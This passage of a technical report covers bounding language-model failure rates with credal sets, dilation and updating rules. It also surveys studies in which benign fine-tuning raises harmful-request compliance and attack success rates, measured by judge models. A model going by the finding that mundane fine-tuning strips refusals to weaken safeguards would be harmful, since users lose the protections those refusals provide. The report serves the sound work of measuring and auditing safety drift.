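| 6 points | 9% / 21% | 31% / 19% | 9% to 31% | 19% to 21% |
| 12 points | 3% / 27% | 37% / 13% | 3% to 37% | 13% to 27% |

With a movement of 6 points, a failure makes the two priors nearly equal, so there is no dilation. With a movement of 12 points, their order reverses and they end up further apart than they began.

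Wasserman and Seidenfeld also give an exact condition for any test with two outcomes. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler propose one for tests with any number of outcomes. Their condition requires each possible result to lower the event's probability under every prior where that probability starts close to its lowest value, and to raise it under every prior where it starts close to its highest.

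These requirements are necessary for dilation, but Nielsen and Stewart (2021) showed in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* that they are not sufficient. In their example, one prior gives an event a probability of 62.5% and another gives it 25%. After one result the two probabilities become 27.3% and 83.3%, and after the other they become 92.3% and 5.6%. Both results meet the requirements, but the range after the first result starts at 27.3%, so it does not contain the original 25%. An assessor can instead check for dilation by calculating the range directly for each possible result.

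### Why the shape of the set matters

Some credal sets are much more prone to dilation than others. Suppose the central prior gives a 20% chance of danger and a 50% chance of a pass, and treats the two as independent. The next table compares three ways to build a set around this prior, each limiting how far the joint probabilities of danger and the test result can move from it.

| Credal set | Range before the test | Range after either result |
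|---|---|---|
| 10% contamination by any distribution | 18% to 28% | 16% to 35% |
| Total variation distance of up to 0.05 | 15% to 25% | 10% to 30% |
| Density ratio of up to 2 | 11% to 33% | 11% to 33% |

If the test and $D$ are independent under the central prior, any amount of contamination causes dilation. If they are dependent, dilation occurs only when the contamination is large enough. In this example, 10% contamination causes no dilation if a pass moves the central prior's estimate by at least 2 points, to 18% or less or to 22% or more.

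The earlier contamination calculations did not have this problem because they applied contamination only to the derivative's failure rate. They kept the usual formula for the chance of passing a test, so a pass always counted in the derivative's favour. In the table, contamination also makes the link between the test and the derivative uncertain.

A density-ratio set behaves better because conditioning leaves its limit unchanged. If no possibility can gain more than a factor of 2 relative to another, the same is true among the possibilities that remain after a result. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report a theorem about sets that are built around the uniform distribution and whose membership does not depend on which outcomes get the higher probabilities. Among these, only density-ratio sets are immune to dilation. A small contamination set can therefore dilate even though a much larger density-ratio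 set cannot.

This immunity is easily lost. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that if an assessor has a range of probabilities for some event and adds independent coins with known chances to the model, a toss will dilate the range for some combination of the event and the coins. An assessor who accepts that fair coins exist can exclude dilation completely only by going back to single probabilities.

### Large samples

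With enough shared data, people who start from different priors usually come to agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind in 1962. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman warned in 1997 that such long-run results can be a poor guide to the short run, and showed that in some robust Bayesian models dilation occurs even in very large samples.

In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen object to treating dilation as the opposite of long-run agreement. A set of priors can dilate at one step and still converge later. The theorem on long-run agreement measures disagreement by the largest difference over all events, whereas dilation concerns one event. In one of their examples, a coin toss widens the range for one event from exactly 50% to between 10% and 90%, while the largest difference between the two priors stays at 80 percentage points.

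A confidence interval shows how dilation can persist as data accumulate. Suppose we take $n$ measurements of an unknown quantity, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and compute the usual 95% interval. Before we see the data, every prior gives a 95% probability that the interval will contain the true value, because the procedure works equally well for all values. Now let the central prior be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with 10% contamination by any distribution. If 100 measurements average exactly 0, the probability that the interval contains the true value ranges from 82% to 98%. With 10,000 measurements it ranges from 36% to over 99%. Other averages give even wider ranges, so the probability dilates whatever the average is.

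The range widens because the worst contaminating distribution puts all its probability just outside the interval, where the data are only about seven times less likely than at the value that fits them best, while the central prior spreads its probability over many values, more and more of which are ruled out as data accumulate. The 1962 theorem does not apply because it requires the priors to agree about which events have probability zero, and a distribution concentrated on one point does not meet that condition. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention a related result by Luis Pericchi and Peter Walley, in which the upper and lower probabilities of a standard interval move apart as the sample grows.

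### Paying to avoid a free test

Critics of imprecise probability argue that it is irrational to become less certain whichever way the evidence turns out. They also object to dilation's effect on decisions. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person with a single prior who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before deciding.

For example, suppose a buyer gains 100 units from deploying a safe model, loses 300 from deploying an unsafe one, and gains nothing from blocking the model. With a 20% chance of danger, deployment has an expected value of $0.8\times100-0.2\times300=20$. Now suppose the buyer has a single prior under which the chance of danger falls to 10% if the parent passes its test and rises to 30% if it fails. The buyer would deploy after a pass, with an expected value of 60, and block after a failure, with a value of 0. The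 two results are equally likely, so the average is 30, and the test is worth 10 units more than deploying without it.

A buyer who does not know the link, and judges by the worst case, does worse. After either result, the chance of danger could be 40%, which would give deployment an expected value of $0.6\times100-0.4\times300=-60$, so the buyer will block the model whatever the test shows. Before the test, deployment has an expected value of 20, so this buyer would pay up to 20 units to prevent the test, even though it is free. Stewart and Nielsen note that Kadane and colleagues call such a payment "negative tuition". Wasserman was among those who found it unacceptable that a person could accept a gamble now while knowing they would reject it after every possible result.

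The buyer can avoid the loss by choosing a plan in advance. Deploying regardless of the test result has an expected value of 20 under every prior in the set, because each gives an overall 20% chance of danger. The two worst cases come from different priors, which can't both be right. But the buyer then has to stick to the plan after seeing the result, when the worst case is −60. Good's theorem doesn't require this commitment, so the critics have found a real drawback of using ranges.

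### Does the range reveal something that was already unknown?

Defenders reply that dilation reveals existing uncertainty instead of creating it, as Constantinos Goutis argued in a published comment on the 1994 paper. In the parent-test example, the assessor knew the chance of danger and the chance of a pass but not the chance of both together. That ignorance had no effect on the 20% figure until the result came in. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed, and described dilation as a way to detect uncertainty hidden in the joint probabilities.

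Philosophers have argued mostly about a harder case, which Pedersen and Wheeler call the mystery coin. Someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin whose chance of heads, $\beta$, is unknown. An honest witness reports that the two coins matched. The chance that both landed heads is $\beta/2$ and the chance that they matched is one half, so given this report, the chance that the fair coin landed heads is $\beta$. If $\beta$ could be almost anything, so could this chance. A report that the coins differed would change the chance to $1-\beta$, which has the same range.

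Roger White (2010) considered dilation a decisive objection to imprecise probabilities. He asked, in effect, how anyone could learn about a fair coin by hearing that it matched a coin they knew nothing about. James Joyce (2011) replied that the report of a match is highly relevant. If the second coin's chance of heads, $\beta$, is 0.9, then a match makes it 90% likely that the fair coin landed heads. We don't know whether $\beta$ is 0.9 or 0.1, so we don't know whether the report makes heads more or less likely, but it is still relevant.

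Pedersen and Wheeler think both are partly right, and point out that independence has several meanings for a set of priors. Two events are completely independent if they are independent under every prior in the set. A weaker condition, epistemic irrelevance, requires only that learning whether one event occurred leaves the range for the other unchanged, and it can hold in one direction but not the other. They therefore propose a model in which learning of a match leaves the fair coin's probability of heads at one half, but learning the fair coin's result still widens the range for a match.

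This compromise is hard to accept as ordinary updating. Under every prior in the original example, the probability of heads given a match equals the probability of a match given heads, so the two ranges can differ only if we use different sets of priors for the two questions. Pedersen and Wheeler do construct the sets differently. They also defend the figure of one half with a betting argument: someone who guesses the fair coin's result by tossing another fair coin has an expected loss of zero, whatever $\beta$ is. But that argument depends on equal stakes, so it would not help a buyer who loses three times as much from an unsafe deployment as they gain from a safe one.

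They do agree with Joyce about cases like the parent test, where the link is unknown. They call dilation *proper* if the set of priors correctly represents what the assessor knows, and *improper* if the set leaves out something the assessor knows. For example, dilation is improper if the assessor knows that a pass cannot be a bad sign but uses a set that allows it to be one. When the link is unknown, the defenders explain the range better, but the range is still a disadvantage for a cautious buyer.

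### Would another updating rule help?

All the calculations so far apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately, which statisticians call the *generalized Bayes rule*. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares it with two alternatives. *Dempster's rule* finds an event's upper probability given a result by dividing the largest probability that both occur by the largest probability of the result. The *Geometric rule* finds the lower probability by dividing the smallest probability that both occur by the smallest probability of the result.

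In the parent-test example, all three formulas give 0 to 40%. The probability of a pass is exactly one half under every prior, so dividing by its largest or smallest value gives the same result.

The updating rules can differ when the probability of the evidence is uncertain. Gong and Meng use the puzzle of three prisoners, one of whom is chosen at random for parole while the other two will be executed. Prisoner A asks the guard to name another prisoner who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If A is the one to be paroled, the guard could have named either B or C, and we do not know which he would prefer. A's chance of parole was one third before the answer. Afterwards, the generalized Bayes rule gives a range from 0 to one half, Dempster's rule gives one half, and the Geometric rule gives 0.

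Each rule gives the same answer if the guard names C instead, so A's chance is certain to rise under Dempster's rule and certain to fall under the Geometric rule. Gong and Meng call this *sure loss*, because a person who bets on such probabilities before and after the guard answers can be certain to lose money. Dempster's rule assumes that, if A is the one to be paroled, the guard was certain to give the name he gave, while the Geometric rule assumes that he was certain to give the other one. Neither assumption can be true for both of his possible answers. The generalized Bayes rule also uses these incompatible assumptions, but only as the ends of a range.

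Gong and Meng prove that the generalized Bayes rule never causes sure loss and never guarantees a narrower range whatever the result, but it gives the widest ranges of the three rules. They also prove that, for a broad class of credal sets, if a test with two outcomes causes dilation under one of the other two rules, it narrows the range after both outcomes under the third. Such guaranteed narrowing is as suspicious as dilation, because an assessor who knows that a test will exclude certain probabilities could exclude them without running it. Switching rules to avoid dilation therefore adds assumptions that the assessor may not be able to defend.

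A developer who decides which parent results to publish is in the same position as the guard in the puzzle. A published pass is weaker evidence if the developer would have withheld a failure, so the assessor needs to know what the developer would have published after a pass and after a failure.

### Three causes of a wide range

A wide range for a derivative can come from too few tests, a weak link to the parent, or dilation. An assessor can tell these causes apart by calculating how more evidence would change the range.

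If the derivative has had too few tests, testing it on more tasks from the operational profile will narrow the range. In Walley's model with two imaginary tests, going from 100 failure-free tests to 1,000 lowers the highest expected failure rate from about 2% to 0.2%.

When a derivative is only weakly linked to its parent, more tests of the parent hardly change the range, as in the earlier example with ten per cent contamination. The assessor needs either evidence about the modification itself, such as how often similar fine-tuning has gone wrong, or tests of the derivative.

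Dilation occurs when the range widens after every possible result of a test. The assessor can check for this before running the test and, if it would happen, should find out how the test's results relate to the safety of derivatives. One way is to compare how often derivatives were unsafe for earlier parents that passed the test and for those that failed. A rough answer can be enough. If the comparison showed that a result changes the 20% chance of danger by at most 4 points in either direction, the range after the test would be 16% to 24%. This is still dilation, but deployment would remain worthwhile after either result because the buyer in the earlier example breaks even at 25%.

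## Imprecise-probability methods tested on language models

Researchers have tried credal sets on language models for at least two purposes: estimating how often a model fails and deciding whether a model should answer a particular question.

### HIP-LLM, from task types to the whole model

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed HIP-LLM for the first purpose. It divides tasks into domains and domains into subdomains. In their experiments, the coding domain contained basic Python problems (MBPP) and data-science problems (DS-1000). The reasoning domain contained yes-or-no questions about short passages (BoolQ) and high-school reading comprehension (RACE-H). The researchers tested four models available in 2025 and started a fresh session for every task.

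The calculation first estimates each subdomain's success rate (one minus its failure rate) by updating a Beta prior with the number of correct answers. All subdomains in a domain share this prior, which has a mean $\mu$ and a strength $\nu$, measured in imaginary tests. Both are unknown, and results from every subdomain in the domain help to estimate them. A good result on one coding dataset therefore slightly raises the estimate for the other coding dataset, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. Results in one domain don't affect the estimates for the other domain.

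The next step applies the operational profile. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the success rate in subdomain $j$ of domain $i$, $\Omega_{ij}$ is that subdomain's share of the domain's tasks, and $W_i$ is the domain's share of all tasks, the success rate of the whole model is

$$\sum_i W_i\sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij}$$

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no data on real use, so they set the shares of reasoning and coding tasks in proportion to the sizes of the datasets, at 85% and 15%.

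Finally, they repeated the calculation for a set of priors. The prior for $\mu$ was a Beta distribution with each parameter anywhere from 1 to 12, so the expected success rate before testing ranged from 8% to 92%. The prior for $\nu$ was a Gamma distribution with both parameters between 1 and 25, so the expected strength was at most 25 imaginary tests. The result is a *posterior envelope*, which gives the lowest and highest probability, over all these priors, that the true success rate is at most $t$, for any $t$.

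Translating an opinion into such intervals can let in priors that the assessor would reject. In one of their examples, an assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, which they translate into a first Beta parameter from 8 to 18 and a second from 2 to 4. The resulting set includes the prior with parameters 8 and 4, whose mean of 67% is well below the assessor's range.

The table shows the measured success rates. The last column applies the weights of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues to the other four.

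| Model | MBPP | DS-1000 | BoolQ | RACE-H | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 49.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 42.0% | 90.9% | 55.2% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 44.7% | 48.3% | 88.3% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 49.3% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.2% |

These figures conflict with the published envelopes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report an expected success rate of roughly 80% to 87% for all four models and rank GPT-4o second. But given GPT-4o's 55.2% on RACE-H, its expected success rate should be about 68%, the lowest of the four. Either the table or the envelopes must be wrong, so the ranking of the real models is unreliable.

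The measured rates still show how much the operational profile matters. If RACE-H questions rise from 10% to 90% of reasoning tasks, GPT-4o's reasoning success rate falls from 87% to 59%, while Sonnet 4.5's falls only from 89% to 85%.

### How much of the width comes from the priors

The clearest evidence comes from simulated data with a known success rate of 58.6%, on which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared HIP-LLM with HiBayES, a similar method that uses a single prior. With 1,900 tests and the correct operational profile, HiBayES gave a 90% credible interval from 54.6% to 60.1%. Across HIP-LLM's priors, the lowest and highest endpoints were 54.5% and 61.0%, an interval about 18% wider. With two less accurate profiles, HIP-LLM's interval was 13% and 19% wider.

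So most of the width came from the limited number of tests. The posterior median moved by only 0.8 percentage points as the prior changed. With 19,000 tests, the two methods gave almost identical intervals. (Two of the three ranges of medians printed for the larger sample lie outside HIP-LLM's own 90% intervals, which is impossible, so the intervals are the safer comparison.)

The priors had little effect because they were equivalent to few imaginary tests, while the real tests contained hundreds of failures. The prior matters more for the parent in the running example, where changing it doubled the upper bound even after 3,000 tests without a failure. All four real models failed on at least 9% of the tasks in every dataset, so the experiments do not show how HIP-LLM performs when failures are rare.

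HIP-LLM also estimates the chance that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure. At a success rate of 81%, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 12%. In the experiments, the range of estimates across priors widened as the number of tasks rose to about six and then narrowed, because a long run of successes has a probability close to zero under every prior. For a model that fails once in a thousand tasks, the range would be widest at around 1,000 tasks.

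Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also studied what happens when a language model remembers earlier tasks. They put 300 BoolQ questions to a model in one continuous session and represented the effect of memory by raising the BoolQ success rate from 91.5% to 94.0% or 94.5%. The envelopes rose smoothly. However, the statistical model behind them still treated the tests as independent, so this experiment does not address the clustering of failures that Salako and Zhao analysed.

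### Miller's error bars and HiBayES

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare HIP-LLM with two earlier methods. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller treats benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population and uses the central limit theorem to calculate confidence intervals, correcting for groups of related questions. Miller also recommends comparing two models on the same questions. HiBayES, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), uses the same kind of hierarchy as HIP-LLM but gives a single posterior from uninformative priors. Both earlier methods assume that the test questions represent real use, whereas HIP-LLM requires the assessor to state the operational profile.

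The choice between these methods should matter little for a large benchmark with many failures. With very few failures, error bars from the central limit theorem can be badly misleading. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't Pass@k* that such intervals can shrink to zero width. The parent in the running example would get an interval from 0% to 0% because its 3,000 results are identical, whereas the exact 95% upper bound is 0.1%.

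### Credal sets made from fine-tuned models

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, built credal sets from models instead of priors. For each of three original models, or backbones, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained five *LoRA adapters* on the same dataset. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts while the backbone stays fixed. The five differed in size, learning rate, random resample of the training data and which parts of the network they changed. A backbone with one adapter is a derivative, so disagreement among a backbone's five derivatives shows how much an answer depends on fine-tuning choices that the data do not determine.

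The credal set contains the five adapters' probability distributions and every weighted average of them. Averaging cannot produce a probability outside the adapters' range, so each answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that any of the five adapters assigns to it. The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns every answer except those whose upper probability is below another answer's lower probability.

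In one of their examples, a passage mentions special holiday meals, and a question then asks what families make for Diwali. The probability that the answer starts with "special" ranged from 3% to 94%, mainly because some adapters were more likely to capitalize the word. The disagreement disappeared when the system compared complete answers by meaning. All the answers it found meant the same thing, and every adapter gave them a combined probability of at least 78%.

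On two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, the system gave a single answer to between 73% and 91% of questions, and at least 90% of those answers were correct for every backbone. It gave single answers less often when the evidence was bad. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, the share fell from 31–48% with the right passage to 4–8% with a wrong one.

Manchingal and colleagues then checked whether the ranges were accurate. They grouped the multiple-choice questions by the midpoint of the chosen answer's range and compared each group's accuracy with its average range. Accuracy was inside the average range in 24 of 30 groups.

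Many of the ranges were very wide, which makes that result less reassuring. For each of the six combinations of backbone and dataset, the most confident group contained 58% to 88% of the questions and had a range only 2 to 4 percentage points wide. Accuracy was inside the range in two of these six groups and below it in the other four. For one backbone on ARC-Challenge, the range implied an error rate of at most 4%, but the actual rate was 6%. In the remaining 24 groups, the ranges covered about half the scale on average, and accuracy was inside the range in 22 of them. All six misses were overconfident, and five were on ARC-Challenge, which the system answered with adapters trained on OpenBookQA.

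Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that five adapters undersample the plausible fine-tunings, so the ranges tend to be too narrow. For a fixed list of possible answers, adding adapters can only widen the ranges. If the adapters were random products of one recipe, a sixth adapter would have a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the first five on any given measurement. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 39 adapters instead of five. Even then, all the adapters could share an error inherited from the backbone.

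### Using a parent's results for its derivative

Neither study bounds an untested derivative's failure rate from its parent's results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues analysed each of their four models using only that model's test results. Manchingal and colleagues had to run all five adapters on every question, and their ranges describe the probability of an answer, not a failure rate. An assessor could measure each adapter's failure rate and report the highest, but a sixth adapter produced by the same random procedure would still have a one-in-six chance of exceeding it.

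*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) uses a credal set to represent possible changes in the distribution that produces the data, and derives bounds on a trained model's error over that set. These changes resemble a change in the operational profile more than a change in the model.

Hariri and colleagues come closer to the problem of derivatives. They suggest using a base model's results as the prior for a fine-tuned model, a full-precision model's results for a quantized one, or an old version's results for a new one. In their algorithm, every earlier trial counts as much as a new one. If the parent answered a question correctly in $s_A$ of $n_A$ trials and the derivative in $s_B$ of $n_B$, the derivative's estimated success rate on that question is

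$$\frac{1+s_A+s_B}{2+n_A+n_B}$$

This is the same as a discount factor of 1. For example, if the parent succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and the derivative in 1 of 4, the estimate for the derivative is 77%, compared with 33% from its own trials alone. With no derivative trials, the formula returns the parent's estimate of 86%.

Hariri and colleagues mainly wanted to rank models after a few trials. They illustrated the idea with biased coins in place of models and left a full study of such priors to later work. Because they used a single prior, the result does not show how much the estimate depends on treating the parent's trials as equal to the derivative's.

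### A proposal for adding model versions to the hierarchy

HIP-LLM could treat versions of a model the way it treats subdomains. This is a proposal, and its figures are illustrative. For one type of task, suppose that the failure rates of the parent, its earlier derivatives and the new derivative are all draws from one Beta distribution with mean $m$ and strength $\nu$. Then $\nu$ measures how similar the versions are. If $\nu$ is very high, they all have nearly the same failure rate, and if it is close to zero, each version either almost never fails or almost always fails.

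The table gives the expected failure rate of an untested derivative, starting from a uniform prior for $m$. The second column uses only the parent's results, which were 3,000 tests with no failures. The third adds the results of ten earlier derivatives, each of which also passed 3,000 tests.

| Strength $\nu$ | Parent only | Parent and ten earlier derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 33% | 7.7% |
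| 1 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 0.29% | 0.026% |
| 1,000 | 0.072% | 0.0066% |
| No limit | 0.033% | 0.0030% |

With data from the parent alone, the range is 0.033% to 33% if the assessor allows every strength. The assessor cannot tell from one version how much versions differ, so the upper bound depends entirely on the lowest strength allowed. A strength of 100 gives the same expected failure rate as a discount factor of about 0.11.

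Earlier derivatives help a great deal, but developers can learn little about the strength itself from versions that passed every test. If $m$ is small enough, eleven versions passing all their tests is consistent with almost any strength. To estimate the strength, developers would need to test many versions on tasks hard enough for some of them to fail, and measure how much their failure rates differ. They would then have to assume that the estimate also applies to easier tasks.

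The proposal also assumes that the new derivative is no more likely to be bad than its parent was. If a type of fine-tuning usually increases failures, the statistical model needs an extra term for the average change, with its own range of priors. Different modifications, such as quantization and fine-tuning, probably need different strengths.

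## Measured changes in failure rates between parents and derivatives

An assessor has to get a no-worse confidence, or a range for *drift* (the change in failure rate from parent to derivative), from earlier pairs of models. Several research groups have measured such pairs since 2025. Nearly all of them count one kind of failure, compliance with harmful requests, and they usually use a language model to judge the answers.

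### Controlled fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless general-purpose datasets. They ran each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and tested every saved version on the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Fine-tuning made the model more compliant in every combination. In the most extreme case, copies of Llama that differed only in the seed complied with anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests, a gap of about 40 requests between models that a developer would document identically.

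To look for the cause, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the training questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Compliance was far lower than after training on the human-written answers, so the new content seems to matter more than the fine-tuning process itself. Unlike the other models, GPT-4o-mini became less compliant after fine-tuning through OpenAI's interface, which they attribute to safeguards that OpenAI adds.

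*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) later tested more models, fine-tuning five on each of four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. The average attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. Averaged over the three benchmarks, individual changes ranged from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 25, and 17 of the 20 fine-tuned models had higher rates than their parents.

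In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) used SafeTune, their software for measuring and repairing safety losses from fine-tuning, to compare 16 fine-tuned models with their parents. Fifteen refused harmful requests less often than their parents, and one refused equally often. Training on mathematics lowered refusal rates by at most 5.6 points, while training on general instructions lowered them by 26 to 44. Training on code lowered the rate by 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 64.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B, so a recipe's effect on one parent can be a very poor guide to its effect on another.

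They also built a clinical assistant by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, but its score on medical exam questions held steady, so a developer who checked only medical accuracy would have missed the change. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports a similar loss from equally mundane data. Fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs of booking-support messages cut the average rate of strong refusals from 42.6% to single digits.

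Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models on each of four tasks and kept the most accurate version of each model for each task, as a practitioner probably would. By their main measure, 5 of the 16 resulting models were no worse than their parents. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 27.0% of requests before training on mathematics and 8.5% afterwards.

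These experiments also bear on whether $c$ is the same for good and bad parents, as unconditional improvement requires. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, the parent that started at 27.0% improved on three of its four tasks, while the three that started below 10% improved on two of twelve. Similarly, among the four parents that Seth and colleagues tested, the two that refused most often lost an average of 24 and 38 points in the three training domains all four shared, while the other two lost 12 and 16. But the safest of the five parents in Wang and colleagues' experiments had the best record, with two of its four derivatives no worse than it was. Four or five parents per study are too few to settle the question, but an assessor has little support for assuming unconditional improvement for fine-tuning.

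### Why the size of a weight change is a poor guide

*Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) gives strong evidence against using the distance between a parent's weights and a derivative's to predict drift in failure rates. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. Over three seeds, their judge flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to attack prompts, up from 5.2% before fine-tuning. They detected no change in English, and the Korean rise was about as large when the training data contained no Korean.

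They then made two random changes to the original weights, each the same size as the real change in every part of the network. One moved the flagged rate by +0.3 points and the other by −0.3, neither distinguishable from zero. The real change, with the same seed, had moved it by 14.1 points.

A simple approximation explains the difference. Let $\delta$ be the change in the weights and $g$ the direction in which the failure rate rises fastest, with a length equal to its slope. For a small change,

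$$\text{drift}\approx g\cdot\delta=\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A random direction among $N$ weights typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt N$. With a million weights that is a thousandth, so almost none of a random change points towards more failures. Fine-tuning chooses its direction from the training data, and that direction can line up with $g$ even if nobody intends it. The approximation also predicts that drift shrinks in proportion to the change. When Nikkumbh and colleagues applied only a quarter of the real change, the flagged rate rose by 4.0 points, about a third of the full 12.7.

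A bound that uses only the size of the change has to assume the worst direction. For Tiny Aya in Korean, it would have to allow at least 14 points of drift for any change of this size, including random changes that had almost no effect. Such a bound could be valid but too loose to use. It would be more dangerous to add random noise to a parent, see no new failures and conclude that all changes of that size are safe, because that would miss the whole effect. The experiment covers one model, one judge and two random changes, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute a general rule that changes are safe whenever random noise of the same size is. Bounds on output divergence avoid this problem because they are based on how the change affected the model's answers, although only on the prompts sampled.

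The amount of training data is also a poor guide to how much a derivative's failure rate will differ from its parent's. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely reduced safety.

### Released models

A buyer is more likely to encounter a derivative that someone else made for their own purposes than one trained on data chosen for a controlled experiment. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit here. It covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, controlled adaptations of open models, and the parents of both. It used general safety benchmarks and domain-specific ones. The changes from parent to derivative were large, and models often improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others.

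Such contradictions make $c$ hard to define, because the same derivative counts as "no worse" or "worse" depending on which benchmark the assessor picks. The assessor could use a low value if every benchmark showed a decline, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics gave fewer harmful answers than its parent on SORRY-Bench and more on another benchmark. In a study by Seth and colleagues, a medical model refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 22.1% of those in AdvBench, which also consists of harmful requests.

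The most relevant benchmark for a derivative may not exist yet. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusals of generic harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to elicit unlawful discrimination in lending, the share of answers that cited a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. (The lending percentages fit a test of 24 prompts, in which case refusals fell from two to none.) The parent already did badly on these prompts, so a finding that the derivative was "no worse" would have given little assurance even if it had been true.

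The effect of medical fine-tuning on safety depends greatly on who did it. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared released medical models with their parents. UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on the model's size. An assessor who put all five in one reference class of medical fine-tunes would get a value of $c$ that describes none of them well.

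*Safety Direction Adapter* took its sample from the census of tagged derivatives described at the start. Its Llama group has seven derivatives of one instruction-tuned parent, excluding an earlier model from which that parent was made. Six of the seven were worse than the parent at resisting harmful requests, but only three were worse at resisting requests for help with cyberattacks. Five were worse at answering harmless requests that sound alarming, and all seven were worse at general knowledge and reasoning. A second group, made from a Qwen3 model, had no average loss of safety.

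Developers also make derivatives of their own models at each stage of training, and even with full control of the data, they cannot assume that the last stage is the safest. Latif and colleagues measured the released stages of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first round of fine-tuning reduced unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 3.0% in the ordinary version and 8.9% in the version trained to reason at length. After two more stages, the ordinary version's rate had risen to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and from 4.8% to 9.8% on a second benchmark, AILuminate. The reasoning version's rate had fallen to 7.6% on SORRY-Bench but risen from 13.8% to 15.3% on AILuminate.

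These results all concern further training of the same network, so an assessor should not apply them to quantized or distilled models. For quantization, Fraser and colleagues cite 2024 experiments suggesting that storing weights in 2 bits makes a model more vulnerable than storing them in 4 or 8. Felicio's comparison of compressed models did not extend to wrong answers. The small drift in the Llama model that learned from its own answers, a case of self-distillation, is encouraging. But ordinary distillation usually trains a different network, which may learn the teacher's skills without its refusals if the training prompts contain few harmful requests.

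### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a judge flags a share $s$ of the harmful answers and a share $f$ of the harmless ones. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is $r$, the measured rate is

$$m=f+(s-f)\,r$$

As long as $s$ is greater than $f$ and both are the same for parent and derivative, the drift measured with the judge has the right direction but the wrong size. However, fine-tuning changes how a model writes, which can also change $s$ and $f$, so a derivative can look worse even though its true rate has not changed.

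Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models they had trained on multiple-choice questions tended to reply to everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter. The judge classed many of these replies as unsafe. Two Qwen models trained this way had measured failure rates of 48.7% and 35.8%, the highest in the experiment. If neither was in fact worse than its parent, 7 of the 16 models would be no worse than their parents, instead of 5.

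To check their judge, Nikkumbh and colleagues first gave the models harmless prompts. The judge flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers after fine-tuning than before. If all of that was error, and the same error affected the answers to attack prompts, the real rise there was 7.2 points instead of 12.7. They then asked people to read the answers without knowing which model had written them. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, where the judge had found 14.1. One author also read some of the answers and detected no significant rise. The model had therefore become less safe, but the judge substantially overstated the change.

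Two judges can also report very different failure rates. With Wang and colleagues' main judge, the attack success rate of one of their Qwen models rose from 31.7% to 42.9%. A second judge, used on a sample of 2,400 answers, counted 56 successful attacks (2.3%) before fine-tuning and 80 (3.3%) after. The drift is 11 points with the first judge and 1 point with the second. Both show a rise, so $c$ is less sensitive than a drift range to the choice of judge, at least when the change is this large.

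### From an audit to a no-worse confidence

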